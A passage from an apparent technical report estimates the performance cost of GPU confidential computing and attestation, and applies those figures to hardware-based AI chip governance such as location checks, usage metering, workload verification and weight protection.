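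Their remedy combines the CPU's report with a signed statement from a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that records which software a machine started. The cloud provider certifies this component. On Google Cloud, obtaining and matching both statements took about 0.6 seconds. With the local server's 1.1-second Intel report, the total would be 1.6 seconds if the statements were produced one after the other, but they can be produced in parallel. If the provider is honest, the method shows that the workload ran on that provider's hardware, but it does not give coordinates. The prototype covers only the CPU and requires Intel TDX, because it uses a running record of software that AMD's reports lack.

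### When the verifier is unreachable

A job that has already started can normally continue without a verifier because it has its keys, and nothing in the startup sequence that Gu and colleagues reconstructed makes a GPU stop when a verification service goes offline. A new job, or one restarting after a crash, may have to wait for the verifier. Asad and Grunseid state that the GPU releases its session keys only after the check succeeds. Gu and colleagues describe the key exchange as happening before the check, with the user switching the GPU to its ready state afterward. In both accounts, an operator who requires a successful check cannot start the job while the verifier is offline.

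An attestation outage can also cause a running job to fail if it needs a new secret, such as another key, partway through. A job that fetched everything at startup would be unaffected. NVIDIA lists encrypted software images, sealed secrets and direct requests from workloads among the features that depend on attestation.

A second verification service doesn't always provide a backup. Intel's service relies on NVIDIA's to check the GPU, so it cannot issue a result if NVIDIA's is down. Unless the site has its own copy of the necessary data, a local verifier on an isolated network also fails because its revocation request times out.

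Attestation can also fail on the host itself. In August 2025, the program that signs Intel reports stopped on one of Phala's servers, and the company's monitoring did not detect it. Because this program has to run on the same physical machine as the workload, every confidential virtual machine on the server lost the ability to attest (Phala, 2025), and a backup verifier elsewhere would not have helped.

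The rule for handling failed checks can slow a job more than the checks do. Suppose an operator checks hourly and pauses the job after any failure until the verifier is available again. If the verifier is available 99.9% of the time, the pauses could take up to 0.1% of the job's time, three times the 0.03% that the checks take. A grace period would prevent most of these pauses, but it would also let a machine that could no longer pass run for longer. The verifier cannot easily distinguish such a machine from an outage, because the host controls the network and can block reports.

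## Evidence on whole clusters, other chips and encryption built into the link

The paired tests described so far used at most eight NVIDIA GPUs in one server. Frontier training uses many thousands, and governance proposals address that scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) focuses on uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. NVIDIA and Noetra Corp. plan a cluster for Japan with 27,500 GPUs. In clusters of this size, much of the traffic crosses a network between servers, and confidential mode sends it by a much slower route.

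### The route between two servers

In an ordinary cluster, the network card reads GPU memory directly and sends the data to a card in another server, which writes it straight into a GPU there. NVIDIA calls this GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access). It bypasses both CPUs. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks it completely on their B200 system, so the data has to pass through both CPUs:

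1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and writes it to the driver's bounce buffer.
2. A CPU core decrypts it into the virtual machine's private memory.
3. The network card can't read private memory either, so the virtual machine copies the data to a second staging area. If the data must stay secret on the network, the CPU first encrypts it again with a key that the other server shares.
4. The other server receives the data and moves it into its own private memory, decrypting it if necessary.
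5. The driver there encrypts the data for the receiving GPU, which fetches and decrypts it.

Asad and Grunseid only outline this route. The second staging area is an inference from their trace, in which network traffic used the Linux kernel's general staging memory. With encryption on the network, CPU software would encrypt or decrypt every byte four times, whereas on the ordinary route the CPUs don't handle the data.

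Asad and Grunseid did not time transfers between servers, and Yin and Wang leave them to future work. The single-server measurements still allow a rough estimate.

### What the detour could do to training

Suppose many servers each train a copy of the 41B dense model from Asad and Grunseid's test and average their gradients after every step. Each of a server's eight GPUs holds an eighth of the model, so its gradients take up about 10 GB at two bytes per value. In a ring all-reduce among many servers, every GPU sends nearly twice that amount, about 20 GB, and receives the same amount.

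If each GPU has its own 400-gigabit network card, which carries 50 GB/s, the exchange takes about 0.4 seconds. In confidential mode, a GPU exchanges data with its CPU at about 10 GB/s, so the exchange would take about 2 seconds if data can flow both ways at full speed, and about 4 seconds if it can flow only one way at a time. Asad and Grunseid found that one CPU core handles each GPU's secure session. A core can process only 13.9 GB/s, so the exchange would probably take at least 3 seconds.

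The model's step took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode on one server. The detour would lengthen that step by another 10 to 23% if none of the exchange overlapped with computation. With good overlap, it could add almost no time.

In a large run, each server has less computation to overlap with each exchange, because a model can usefully learn from only so many examples in one step and adding servers eventually leaves less work for each. With a tenth of the work per server, the ordinary step would take about 1.4 seconds. That is long enough to hide a 0.4-second exchange but not one of 2 to 4 seconds, which would make the step take 1.5 to 3 times as long. A performance loss measured on one server could therefore be far too low for a cluster, even if every server performs exactly as it did in the test.

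The estimate is optimistic in assuming that all eight GPUs can copy at full speed at once. It also assumes well-adapted communication software. When Yin and Wang disabled NVLink in a confidential machine, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to ordinary network software and managed only about 10 MB/s. At that speed, the exchange would take more than half an hour. Encryption can't be the main cause, since encrypted copies run about a thousand times faster. The low speed comes from unprepared software rather than a hardware limit.

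Operators could reduce the traffic by exchanging gradients less often or storing them in fewer bits, though either change can affect how well the model learns.

Small messages would also be slower. A tiny encrypted copy takes about 35 to 40 µs, and a message between servers needs one at each end, which adds 70 to 80 µs, excluding network time. If a model exchanged data between servers 120 times per token, these copies alone would take 8 to 10 ms per token. A whole decode step for MiniMax-M2.7 with one user normally takes only 5.8 ms. Operators usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server to avoid this kind of delay, but they may spread a large model's experts over several servers.

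### Serving with separate prefill and decode

Some services run prefill on one group of servers and decode on another, so that long prompts don't interrupt other users' answers. The prefill servers must send each request's key-value cache to the decode servers, usually by RDMA. Asad and Grunseid expect this arrangement to be harder to set up in confidential mode, but they did not test it.

Bandwidth may not be the main problem. In Llama 3.1 405B, the cache for a 65,000-token document takes up 33 GB, or about 4 GB on each of eight GPUs. Sending it would take about 0.08 seconds by the ordinary route. At 10 GB/s, the detour would take 0.4 seconds if its stages overlap, and at least 0.8 seconds if each GPU's copy must finish before the next stage begins. Computing the cache takes about 26 seconds at the speed assumed earlier for this model, so the slower transfer would lengthen the user's wait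 by only 1 to 3%.

The decode servers could slow down more, because large cache copies may delay the scheduler's small ones, as Yin and Wang concluded from their cache-restore test. A dedicated decode server receives a cache for every new request, and each arrival could delay the next token for every request it is already serving.

An operator can avoid the network by putting prefill and decode on different GPUs in the same confidential machine. At the 510 GB/s that Yin and Wang measured between two B300s, moving 4 GB takes about 8 ms. Using one machine limits how flexibly the operator can divide GPUs between the two phases, but it keeps the caches away from the CPUs.

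### How encryption moves into the link

The detour exists because a confidential virtual machine doesn't let devices into its private memory. TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, gives it a way to check a device and then admit it. A companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts the PCIe link with circuits at each end. Together they work roughly as follows:

1. The CPU's security software asks the GPU for its certificates and for measurements of its firmware.
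2. The two ends of the PCIe link receive shared keys, and their circuits start encrypting and authenticating the traffic.
3. The GPU locks the settings that control how the virtual machine reaches it, so that the host can't change them unnoticed.
4. The virtual machine checks the evidence and the locked settings, and decides whether to accept the GPU.
5. Once it accepts, the CPU lets the GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. If someone changes a locked setting, the GPU leaves its trusted state and loses this access.

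After that, data no longer has to pass through a bounce buffer, and a CPU core no longer has to encrypt it. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that both the CPU and the GPU must support the standards, and that any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted traffic. They say this method is faster than bounce buffers but give no measurements. The table shows how it should affect the overheads measured so far.

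| Source of the slowdown | Measured size | Likely effect of TDISP |
|---|---|---|
| Large copies between CPU and GPU | About 80% less bandwidth in one context | Mostly removed |
| Readbacks that block the scheduler | Up to 39% of throughput in unpatched SGLang | Mostly removed |
| Kernel launches | 12 to 19 µs each on one Blackwell GPU | Unclear |
| Fixed delay per exchange between GPUs | 10 to 15 µs on the B300 | Probably remains |
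| NVLink encryption | 11 to 18% of bandwidth for large writes | Remains |
| Loss of multicast in the switches | No separate measurement | Remains |
| CPU memory encryption | No separate measurement | Remains |

TDISP's effect on kernel launches is the hardest to predict. The GPU could read its commands straight from private memory, which would help if the launch delay comes from staging and encrypting them. It would help less if the delay comes from the earlier setup that Verma and Drean observed, because that setup may still be needed.

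The delay in exchanges between GPUs is less likely to change because it arises on NVLink, while TDISP and IDE protect PCIe. Verma and Drean also regard the loss of multicast as structural.

They expect TDISP to close much of the remaining performance gap. That is plausible for unmodified vLLM, model loading and cache restoration, because slow or blocking copies delay all three. An adapted engine on one GPU would gain little, since it loses only about 1%. The benefit for training on one server is more doubtful. Apart from commands, little of the training traffic crosses PCIe, so TDISP would shorten training steps much only if slow launches cause most of the loss and TDISP speeds them up.

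TDISP could help large clusters most, but only if both the GPU and the network card support it. Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA could then work inside the trusted boundary. IDE protects the data only as far as the card, so the card would also have to encrypt the network traffic. If CPU software encrypted it instead, the data would have to return to CPU memory and much of the benefit would disappear.

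### What NVIDIA ships

TDISP was not in general use with NVIDIA's GPUs in mid-2026. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described it as a future option for the B100 and B200, which already have the necessary hardware. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system. That month, Verma and Drean were still waiting for wider software support, including in the Linux kernel. Every Blackwell result in the earlier sections therefore comes from the bounce-buffer design.

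NVIDIA has been faster to increase the number of GPUs that can share protection. According to 新浪网, it announced in October 2026 that confidential computing now covers Grace Blackwell NVL72, a rack in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs. It also added two eight-GPU systems with Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Google Cloud is extending support to its instances with GB300 NVL72 racks.

A bigger NVLink group could reduce network traffic even without TDISP. In the training example, the GPUs in a rack could first add up their gradients over NVLink. Each GPU would then send a seventy-second of the total to other racks instead of an eighth, which cuts its network traffic from 20 GB to about 2.3 GB. At 10 GB/s, that takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. But the 10 GB/s figure comes from servers with Intel CPUs and a PCIe link. Grace Blackwell connects NVIDIA's own CPU to the GPU through NVLink-C2C, whose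 speed in confidential mode could be quite different.

VentureBeat describes NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs, as encrypting every bus in the rack, including all NVLink connections. NVIDIA presented it in January 2026, and partners were due to release systems in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). NVIDIA's product page listed the rack as "Available Now" in June and "in full production" by August.

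The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack may be available before a confidential mode that spans it. 新浪网's list of systems in the October expansion includes the two smaller Rubin machines but not the NVL72. By December, NVIDIA was describing rack-scale confidential computing as a feature of the NVL72, without saying which software release enables it. There is reason for caution because NVIDIA described encrypted links between Hopper GPUs in 2023 and later released the eight-GPU mode without them.

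### Speed claims for Rubin

NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" for the Vera Rubin rack but publishes no paired test of it. Its figure of up to 98% comes from the B300. *Entretien Dion Harris, directeur HPC et IA pour l'industrie chez Nvidia* (Le Monde Informatique, July 2026) quotes Harris, an NVIDIA senior director, in its headline on deploying confidential computing with no effect on performance. That claim does not hold in general, because NVIDIA's own B300 results show losses of up to 7.5%.

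Rubin's overhead could be lower or higher than Blackwell's. Rubin has new CPUs and a different CPU–GPU link, so the slow copies and launches measured on Intel servers may not occur on it. But any fixed delay matters more on faster chips. WWT, a technology reseller, gives the new NVLink's bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s. At that speed, a link could carry 36 MB in 10 µs, so an unchanged delay of 10 to 15 µs would be far longer than the transfer for most small messages.

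Rubin's performance in confidential mode will also depend on whether its switches can add up partial results, which Blackwell's can't do in that mode. NVIDIA describes the GPUs, CPUs and interconnects as one security domain. If the switches can decrypt data inside that domain, multicast could be available again in confidential mode.

A useful test would run the same model on one Vera Rubin rack with confidential computing on and off, then repeat the comparison on two racks. The two-rack test matters because a 72-GPU rack is a small part of a frontier cluster. The planned Japanese system would fill 382 such racks, and a protected domain that ends at the edge of each rack does not cover the traffic between them.

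### Accelerators from other makers

The NVIDIA figures don't transfer to AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend processors. Much of the slowdown depends on how NVIDIA's driver submits commands, how many secure channels the GPU's copy engines have and which parts of the system NVIDIA's design treats as trusted. Another maker's chip could lose much more or much less performance with the same cipher.

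*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design that builds protection into the GC200, a processor from the British chip company Graphcore. The chip has its own root of trust for attestation and its own encryption engines, which can keep up with the PCIe link. Data and models stay encrypted until they are inside the chip, so the host can't read them and the design doesn't need a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

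Vaswani and colleagues estimate an overhead of less than 5% for standard training workloads. They tested real silicon on a development board, which is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the protection was experimental and the models were small by current standards. The result shows that a chip can encrypt its traffic at full link speed without a CPU core in the path. It is weak evidence about the overhead in a cluster, where traffic between thousands of chips would matter more than the link to the host.

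A governance rule that covered several makers would need comparable protection on all of their chips. Baker and colleagues say that developing open, carefully vetted hardware designs for confidential computing and adopting them in leading AI chips are both unsolved research tasks. They also warn that insecure chips already in use might have to be replaced. Tests that compare speed with confidential computing on and off can't measure that expense.

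## What the numbers imply for always-on governance features

Most proposals to govern AI chips through hardware would use only some parts of confidential mode. Checking firmware requires only an occasional signed report, while protecting a model's weights requires continuous isolation and encryption. The published throughput losses cover the whole confidential stack, so they overstate the slowdown from lighter features and may understate the slowdown from the heaviest ones.

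The proposals contain little about speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists how to measure AI workloads with little performance overhead as an open research question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility and notes that nobody has yet worked out the performance overhead of one leading design. The table matches six proposed features to the nearest measurements.

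| Feature | What it needs from the chip | Nearest measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware checks | A signed report at intervals | 0.03 to 0.23% of machine time, if all work stops for an hourly check |
| Location checks | A quick signed reply to a distant server | No direct measurement, probably close to zero |
| Usage metering | Counters and a signed total | No direct measurement, probably small without confidential mode |
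| Workload verification | Protected links, logs and re-runs of samples | 10 to 32% of training throughput on one server, plus unmeasured network and logging costs |
| Confidential model evaluation | Confidential mode during the evaluation | About 1% to more than half of inference throughput, for a short time |
| Protection of weights | Confidential mode at all times | The same losses for inference and 10 to 32% for training, all day |

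### Identity and firmware checks

A GPU can sign a report on its identity and firmware without encrypting its traffic with the CPU or other GPUs. The faster hourly check would take 0.03% of machine time, about a hundredth of even a 3% throughput loss from confidential mode.

The way vendors package their software could erase this advantage. In both published attestation tests, the GPU was assigned to a confidential virtual machine. If a vendor's tools sign reports only when confidential mode is on, an operator who needs only attestation will still incur the mode's full slowdown, even though attestation doesn't require the mode. A regulator could avoid this by requiring signed reports but not confidential mode.

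Without the CPU's evidence, a report from the GPU would contain no information about the virtual machine or the model, but it could still identify the chip and its firmware. That is enough for a chip registry or a rule against outdated firmware.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of delay. Using several servers can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an earlier estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

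Full attestation is too slow and irregular to serve as the reply in a location check, which estimates distance from the reply's delay. The server can subtract processing time from that delay only if the processing time is predictable. In the attestation test by Schambach and colleagues, the standard deviation was 30 ms, which corresponds to 3,000 km. Location checks therefore need a small signing operation that always takes nearly the same time. The GPU's cores don't need to take part, so the loss of computing time should be negligible.

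The practical problems with location checks are accuracy and connectivity rather than performance. An indirect network route or congestion can make a chip appear farther away than it is, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that false positives could disrupt legitimate users. They also ask how the checks could work in data centers that keep their machines off the internet for security.

The United States is close to requiring location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced AI processors to prevent smuggling, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last one needed to attach three of them, including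 the Chip Security Act, to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

The Chip Security Act would not require confidential mode. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts security mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical ones such as periodic audits. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement, using techniques already feasible on the day of enactment, which favors existing software over new chip designs.

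Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the bill's options as inspections, company attestations (statements by a business, not reports signed by hardware) and location pings. Even the strictest option would have a GPU signal its location only when it comes online, so a chip that runs for weeks between restarts would lose no noticeable computing time.

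The industry has disagreed more about feasibility than about speed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could implement them. Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine.

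NVIDIA's products are better evidence than Foster's recollection. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in. Faisal reports that NVIDIA will now require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI accelerators) outside the United States to adopt the software, so that NVIDIA can track processors for US government audits. Tracking that began as optional will therefore become compulsory for some customers even without the act. Neither account includes a measurement of the software's overhead.

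Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require operators to have a license to run advanced GPUs and would prevent a chip from connecting until someone had verified it. This would go beyond occasional reports, because a chip that failed the check would not work.

### Usage metering and the conflict over counters

A meter records how much computing a chip has done, so that a regulator can estimate the size of a training run. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari describes three ways to build a meter:

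- Thousands of small security blocks could sit across the chip, each counting down an allowance and cutting off a piece of essential logic when it runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari considers that budget tight once the blocks include defenses against physical attacks.
- A separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure could inspect everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is the design whose performance cost Ansari calls an open question.
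- Firmware could read the performance counters that GPUs already have. On the H100 these track arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic on the links. This is the cheapest method and, in Ansari's view, the easiest to defeat, because the counters were made for debugging.

Blackwell's encrypted links give a rough idea of how much a guarantee processor might slow traffic. Even with dedicated circuits, the links lost up to 18% of their bandwidth on large writes. A processor that also had to interpret the traffic could slow it further, unless it worked on a copy while the original data went ahead.

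The third design, a meter that depends on performance counters, can't run in production confidential mode on current chips because that mode disables the counters for security. NVIDIA's developer setting would restore them, but they could then reveal what the chip is doing.

The conflict should be solvable, because a meter needs far less detail than a profiler. Asad and Grunseid report 627 trillion operations per second in training. If that is the rate for one GPU, 10,000 of them would take about 18 days to reach a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and one hour would account for only 0.2% of it. Firmware inside the protected boundary could read the counters, add them up and sign one total per hour, which would reveal much less about a model than readings every few microseconds. NVIDIA would have to write and secure that firmware.

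Power draw and GPU utilization remain available in confidential mode, but Asad and Grunseid found faulty GPU states that show neither reliably measures work.

O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for metering clock cycles, which are fairly easy to count and hard to tamper with. But the clock also runs while a GPU waits for data. If confidential mode reduces throughput by 25%, the same training run takes 33% more cycles, and an allowance set in cycles covers 25% less training. A regulator would have to adjust the allowance for confidential mode or count arithmetic operations instead.

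A meter can also control a license that expires after a set amount of work. Checking a new license's signature would take little time, but a late license could slow training severely. Ansari mentions a scheme in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. In training, the other GPUs must wait for the slowest one at every step, so one lapsed license could make an entire run up to 100 times slower. Licenses that cover less work give a regulator closer control, but they need more frequent renewal, which creates more chances for one to arrive late.

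### Verifying a whole training run

Workload verification would establish what data and code, and how much computing, went into a model. In the version Baker and colleagues describe for on-chip security features, AI chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. They write that even with trusted system software, recognizing what a program does when its author has tried to disguise it remains an unsolved problem.

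Ansari says the central limitation of GPU confidential computing is its lack of multi-GPU support. That was already out of date in April 2026, since Hopper and Blackwell both had eight-GPU modes. The network between servers is now the larger obstacle.

One proposed method relies on samples of the training process:

1. During training, firmware on the chips periodically saves the model's weights.
2. It computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each snapshot and stores it or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
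3. Inspectors choose some chips and examine their logs.
4. On a cluster that both sides trust, they repeat parts of the training and compare the results with the saved snapshots.

The earlier measurements can be used to roughly estimate the overhead of logging. A snapshot from which the verifier can restart training is the same size as an ordinary checkpoint, about 574 GB for a 41B model, and saving one every hour would take less than 0.2% of the GPUs' time. Fingerprinting each snapshot would take about 17 minutes at the 0.55 GB per second implied by Bodea and colleagues' test, but a CPU could do this while training continued. Keeping every snapshot would require about 14 TB of storage a day.

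Repeating 1% of a run would take about 1% of the run's computing, on a separate cluster that someone has to build and guard. The method works only if the repeated calculation closely matches the original. Parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, which produces small rounding differences. Forcing a fixed order can slow training, so the method may also slow the original run.

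The verifier must also know that no undeclared chips took part. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and giving the keys only to approved partners. Training tests on Blackwell include encrypted links between GPUs, so the slowdown they measured is a reasonable guide for one server. No benchmark covers the traffic between servers. By the earlier estimate, encrypting that traffic could make each step of a large run take 1.5 to 3 times as long without new hardware.

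Some governance features would slow communication on purpose. Ansari discusses a proposal to cap a chip's traffic outside its approved group at 1 GB/s, about a tenth of the rate at which one GPU can exchange data with its CPU in confidential mode. O'Gara and colleagues consider adding delay to PCIe so that an owner cannot get around such a limit by routing traffic through the CPU. The inference tests on unadapted engines suggest that this delay could also slow jobs that run on a single GPU and have no need to get around the limit.

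External devices might avoid some of this overhead. Baker and colleagues describe network taps that copy the data passing between chips and check it against the declared workload. A passive tap need not delay the traffic, but it can't interpret encrypted data without the keys, so a cluster using both taps and encrypted links would have to share its keys with the tap. Taps and link encryption are therefore partly competing designs, and adding their overheads may count the same function twice.

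### Evaluating and protecting a model

In a confidential evaluation, an outside auditor runs tests on a model without seeing its weights, and the developer need not see the tests. Confidential mode only has to be on while the tests run. If an evaluation normally takes 10,000 accelerator-hours and the mode reduces throughput by 25%, the evaluation takes 3,333 more accelerator-hours, or two minutes of work by a fleet of 100,000 accelerators. The overhead would be acceptable here even with badly adapted software.

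The auditor must also know that the tested model is the one the developer deploys. The deployed service could prove this by fingerprinting its weights when it loads them. That would take minutes per server at the speed above, unless the operator reuses the result or fingerprints several files in parallel.

Among governance features, the published overheads best describe weight protection. The weights are at risk whenever they are in use, so confidential mode would have to stay on for all inference and training with the protected model. O'Gara and colleagues note that encrypting the links between chips would stop an attacker from tapping them to read the weights.

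Confidential mode protects against only some kinds of copying. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists protecting weights in a TEE as a defense against both model extraction and distillation. A TEE could stop a host administrator from stealing the weights, but distillation uses the model's answers, which the service sends to its customers anyway. A developer worried mainly about distillation would get little protection in return for the slowdown.

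### A fleet of 100,000 accelerators

A hypothetical operator has 100,000 accelerators running at full capacity, with 60,000 serving models and 40,000 training them. If a group of *N* accelerators loses a fraction *o* of its throughput, the operator needs *N* × *o*/(1 − *o*) more accelerators to make up for it.

| Assumption | Extra for inference | Extra for training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly attestation, all work stops for 1.16 s | 19 | 13 | 32 |
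| Hourly attestation, all work stops for 8.3 s | 139 | 92 | 231 |
| Tuned confidential mode (3% and 11% losses) | 1,860 | 4,940 | 6,800 |
| Untuned confidential mode (25% loss on both) | 20,000 | 13,333 | 33,333 |

In the tuned case, inference needs about 1,860 more accelerators (60,000 × 0.03/0.97) and training needs about 4,940 more (40,000 × 0.11/0.89). The 3% loss is close to the repeated results for MiniMax on patched SGLang, and the 11% loss lies between the two bf16 training results from the same team. The 25% loss is typical of unpatched vLLM on Blackwell and falls within the range that Verma and Drean measured for fine-tuning.

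Confidential mode thus requires about 200 times as many extra accelerators as hourly attestation with tuned software, and about 1,000 times as many without tuning. People debating the overhead of hardware governance could therefore be wrong by three orders of magnitude if they don't specify the feature.

In the tuned case, the result depends on how the fleet is split between inference and training. An all-inference fleet would need about 3,100 more accelerators and an all-training fleet about 12,400. Each percentage point of the fleet that moves from inference to training adds about 93. In the untuned case, the split makes no difference because both losses are 25%.

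Large training runs could raise the total much more than a change in the mix. Suppose 10,000 of the training accelerators work on one run across many servers, and the slow network route makes each step take twice as long. That run would need another 10,000 accelerators, compared with about 1,240 at an 11% loss, and the total number of extra accelerators for the fleet would rise from 6,800 to about 15,600. Nobody has measured such a run, so the tuned figure is best read as an estimate for a fleet whose jobs each fit in one server.

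The 3% inference loss is also a favorable figure because it assumes fairly long answers. The same server lost about 14% with answers of 256 tokens. If half of the inference accelerators served short answers at that loss, inference would need about 5,800 extra accelerators instead of 1,860.

### Optional use and always-on use

Customers can now choose confidential mode only for jobs where privacy is worth the slowdown. A company can turn it on for a chatbot that slows by 2% and leave it off for a training run that would slow by 30%. The average slowdown among voluntary users is therefore likely to be smaller than it would be if every job in a fleet had to use the mode.

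An always-on rule would also cover the workloads that slow down the most, and a small number of these can account for much of the extra hardware needed. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 accelerators run jobs that lose 60% of their throughput, close to the worst result for speculative decoding. Making up that loss would take 7,500 more accelerators. The other 95,000, with the tuned losses and the same mix as before, would need about 6,460 more. So 5% of the fleet would account for more than half of the extra hardware.

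Operators would try to avoid a 60% loss. They could stop using speculative decoding, keep more models loaded, or split a large model across GPUs instead of fetching its weights from the CPU. Each change has a downside, such as losing the faster answers that speculative decoding is meant to provide, but the best option would often be better than the measured worst case.

Universal use of confidential mode would also give developers a strong reason to adapt their software. Most deployments still run without it, so an engine's developers gain little from redesigning their scheduler around it. In the example, tuning the software saves about 26,500 accelerators, which would pay for a great deal of engineering. The known fixes, such as the worker-thread readback, are also small changes.

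This argument is convincing for inference, where working patches exist. It is weaker for training, where neither team that tested eight-GPU servers reports a comparable fix. Software also can't restore the additions that Blackwell's switches would otherwise perform. A rule with a short deadline could therefore cause performance losses near the untuned figures for the first year or more, especially for operators without their own engineers. Phasing in the rule, starting with engines that NVIDIA has already adapted, would reduce this problem.

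A rule limited to exported chips would put less pressure on developers to adapt, because those who serve mainly domestic customers could keep optimizing for ordinary mode while foreign operators bore the slowdown.

Regulators could also require confidential mode for only a random sample of jobs. If the sample covered 5% of the fleet at any time, the tuned overhead would fall from 6,800 accelerators to about 340, plus the time spent resetting GPUs to change modes. Sampling might work for checking declared workloads, though the operator would know which jobs were being observed. It would not protect weights, because a thief could wait until the mode was off.

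### Debugging, repairs and false alarms

The limits on profiling in confidential mode also make software harder to optimize. If they left a fleet's software 1% slower than it could have been, the operator would need about 1,010 more accelerators, roughly 30 times as many as hourly attestation would require. A paired test would not show this loss because it runs the same finished software in both modes.

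A small exempt pool of development machines would solve much of the problem. Baker and colleagues are concerned only with very large uses of chips, so a proposal like theirs might allow a few hundred exempt chips. However, some faults appear only at full scale, and engineers could not reproduce them on a small pool.

Errors that are rare on one chip become frequent in a large cluster. Suppose a tamper sensor gives one false alarm per chip every ten years, and each alarm stops the whole job for ten minutes. A run on 10,000 chips would have about 2.7 alarms a day and lose 1.9% of its time. That is more than eight times the loss from the slower hourly attestation. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about false alerts in clusters of thousands of chips, though without these numbers.

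Sealed enclosures could keep operators from repairing failed hardware and would have to dissipate the heat that AI chips produce. If technicians aren't allowed to open a server, the operator must either wait for an authorized inspector or keep more spares.

New hardware would also take years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to deploy widely enough. For features that existing chips can't support, replacing old chips early could cost more than any slowdown measured so far. Location checks and signed firmware reports have a large advantage because they can build on hardware that operators already own.

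### When the owner is the attacker

A customer who rents a confidential server wants protection from the company that operates it. A governance feature often has to protect its meter, keys and reports from the chip's owner, who may keep the chip in a private building for years. Ansari cites a RAND report finding that the H100's existing security features do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack. The attestation keys already extracted from Intel machines show that this is a practical concern.

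The features with the least performance overhead depend heavily on those keys. If an owner could copy a chip's private key to a machine in an approved country, that machine could answer location pings while the real chip ran elsewhere. More frequent checks would not expose the fraud, because each reply would carry a valid signature.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. Ansari expects commercial companies to look mainly for flaws in software and license checks, which signed firmware can make harder to exploit. States could probe or alter individual chips in specialized laboratories, but doing this to thousands of chips would be very expensive. Ansari therefore argues for hardware that leaves evidence of tampering for inspectors to find, rather than unbreakable hardware.

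This standard is reasonable for a meter that must be accurate across a whole fleet, since cheating on a few chips changes the total very little. It is less adequate for limiting cluster size or protecting model weights. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a few compromised chips could carry averaged gradients between groups that are supposed to be separate. Weight protection fails if even one copy is stolen.

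Encrypting GPU memory against physical attacks could change the performance figures, because every read of the weights would pass through a cipher. Memory bandwidth often limits decode speed, so a 5% drop in bandwidth could lengthen each decode step by about 5%, and neither CUDA graphs nor a better scheduler would recover the time.
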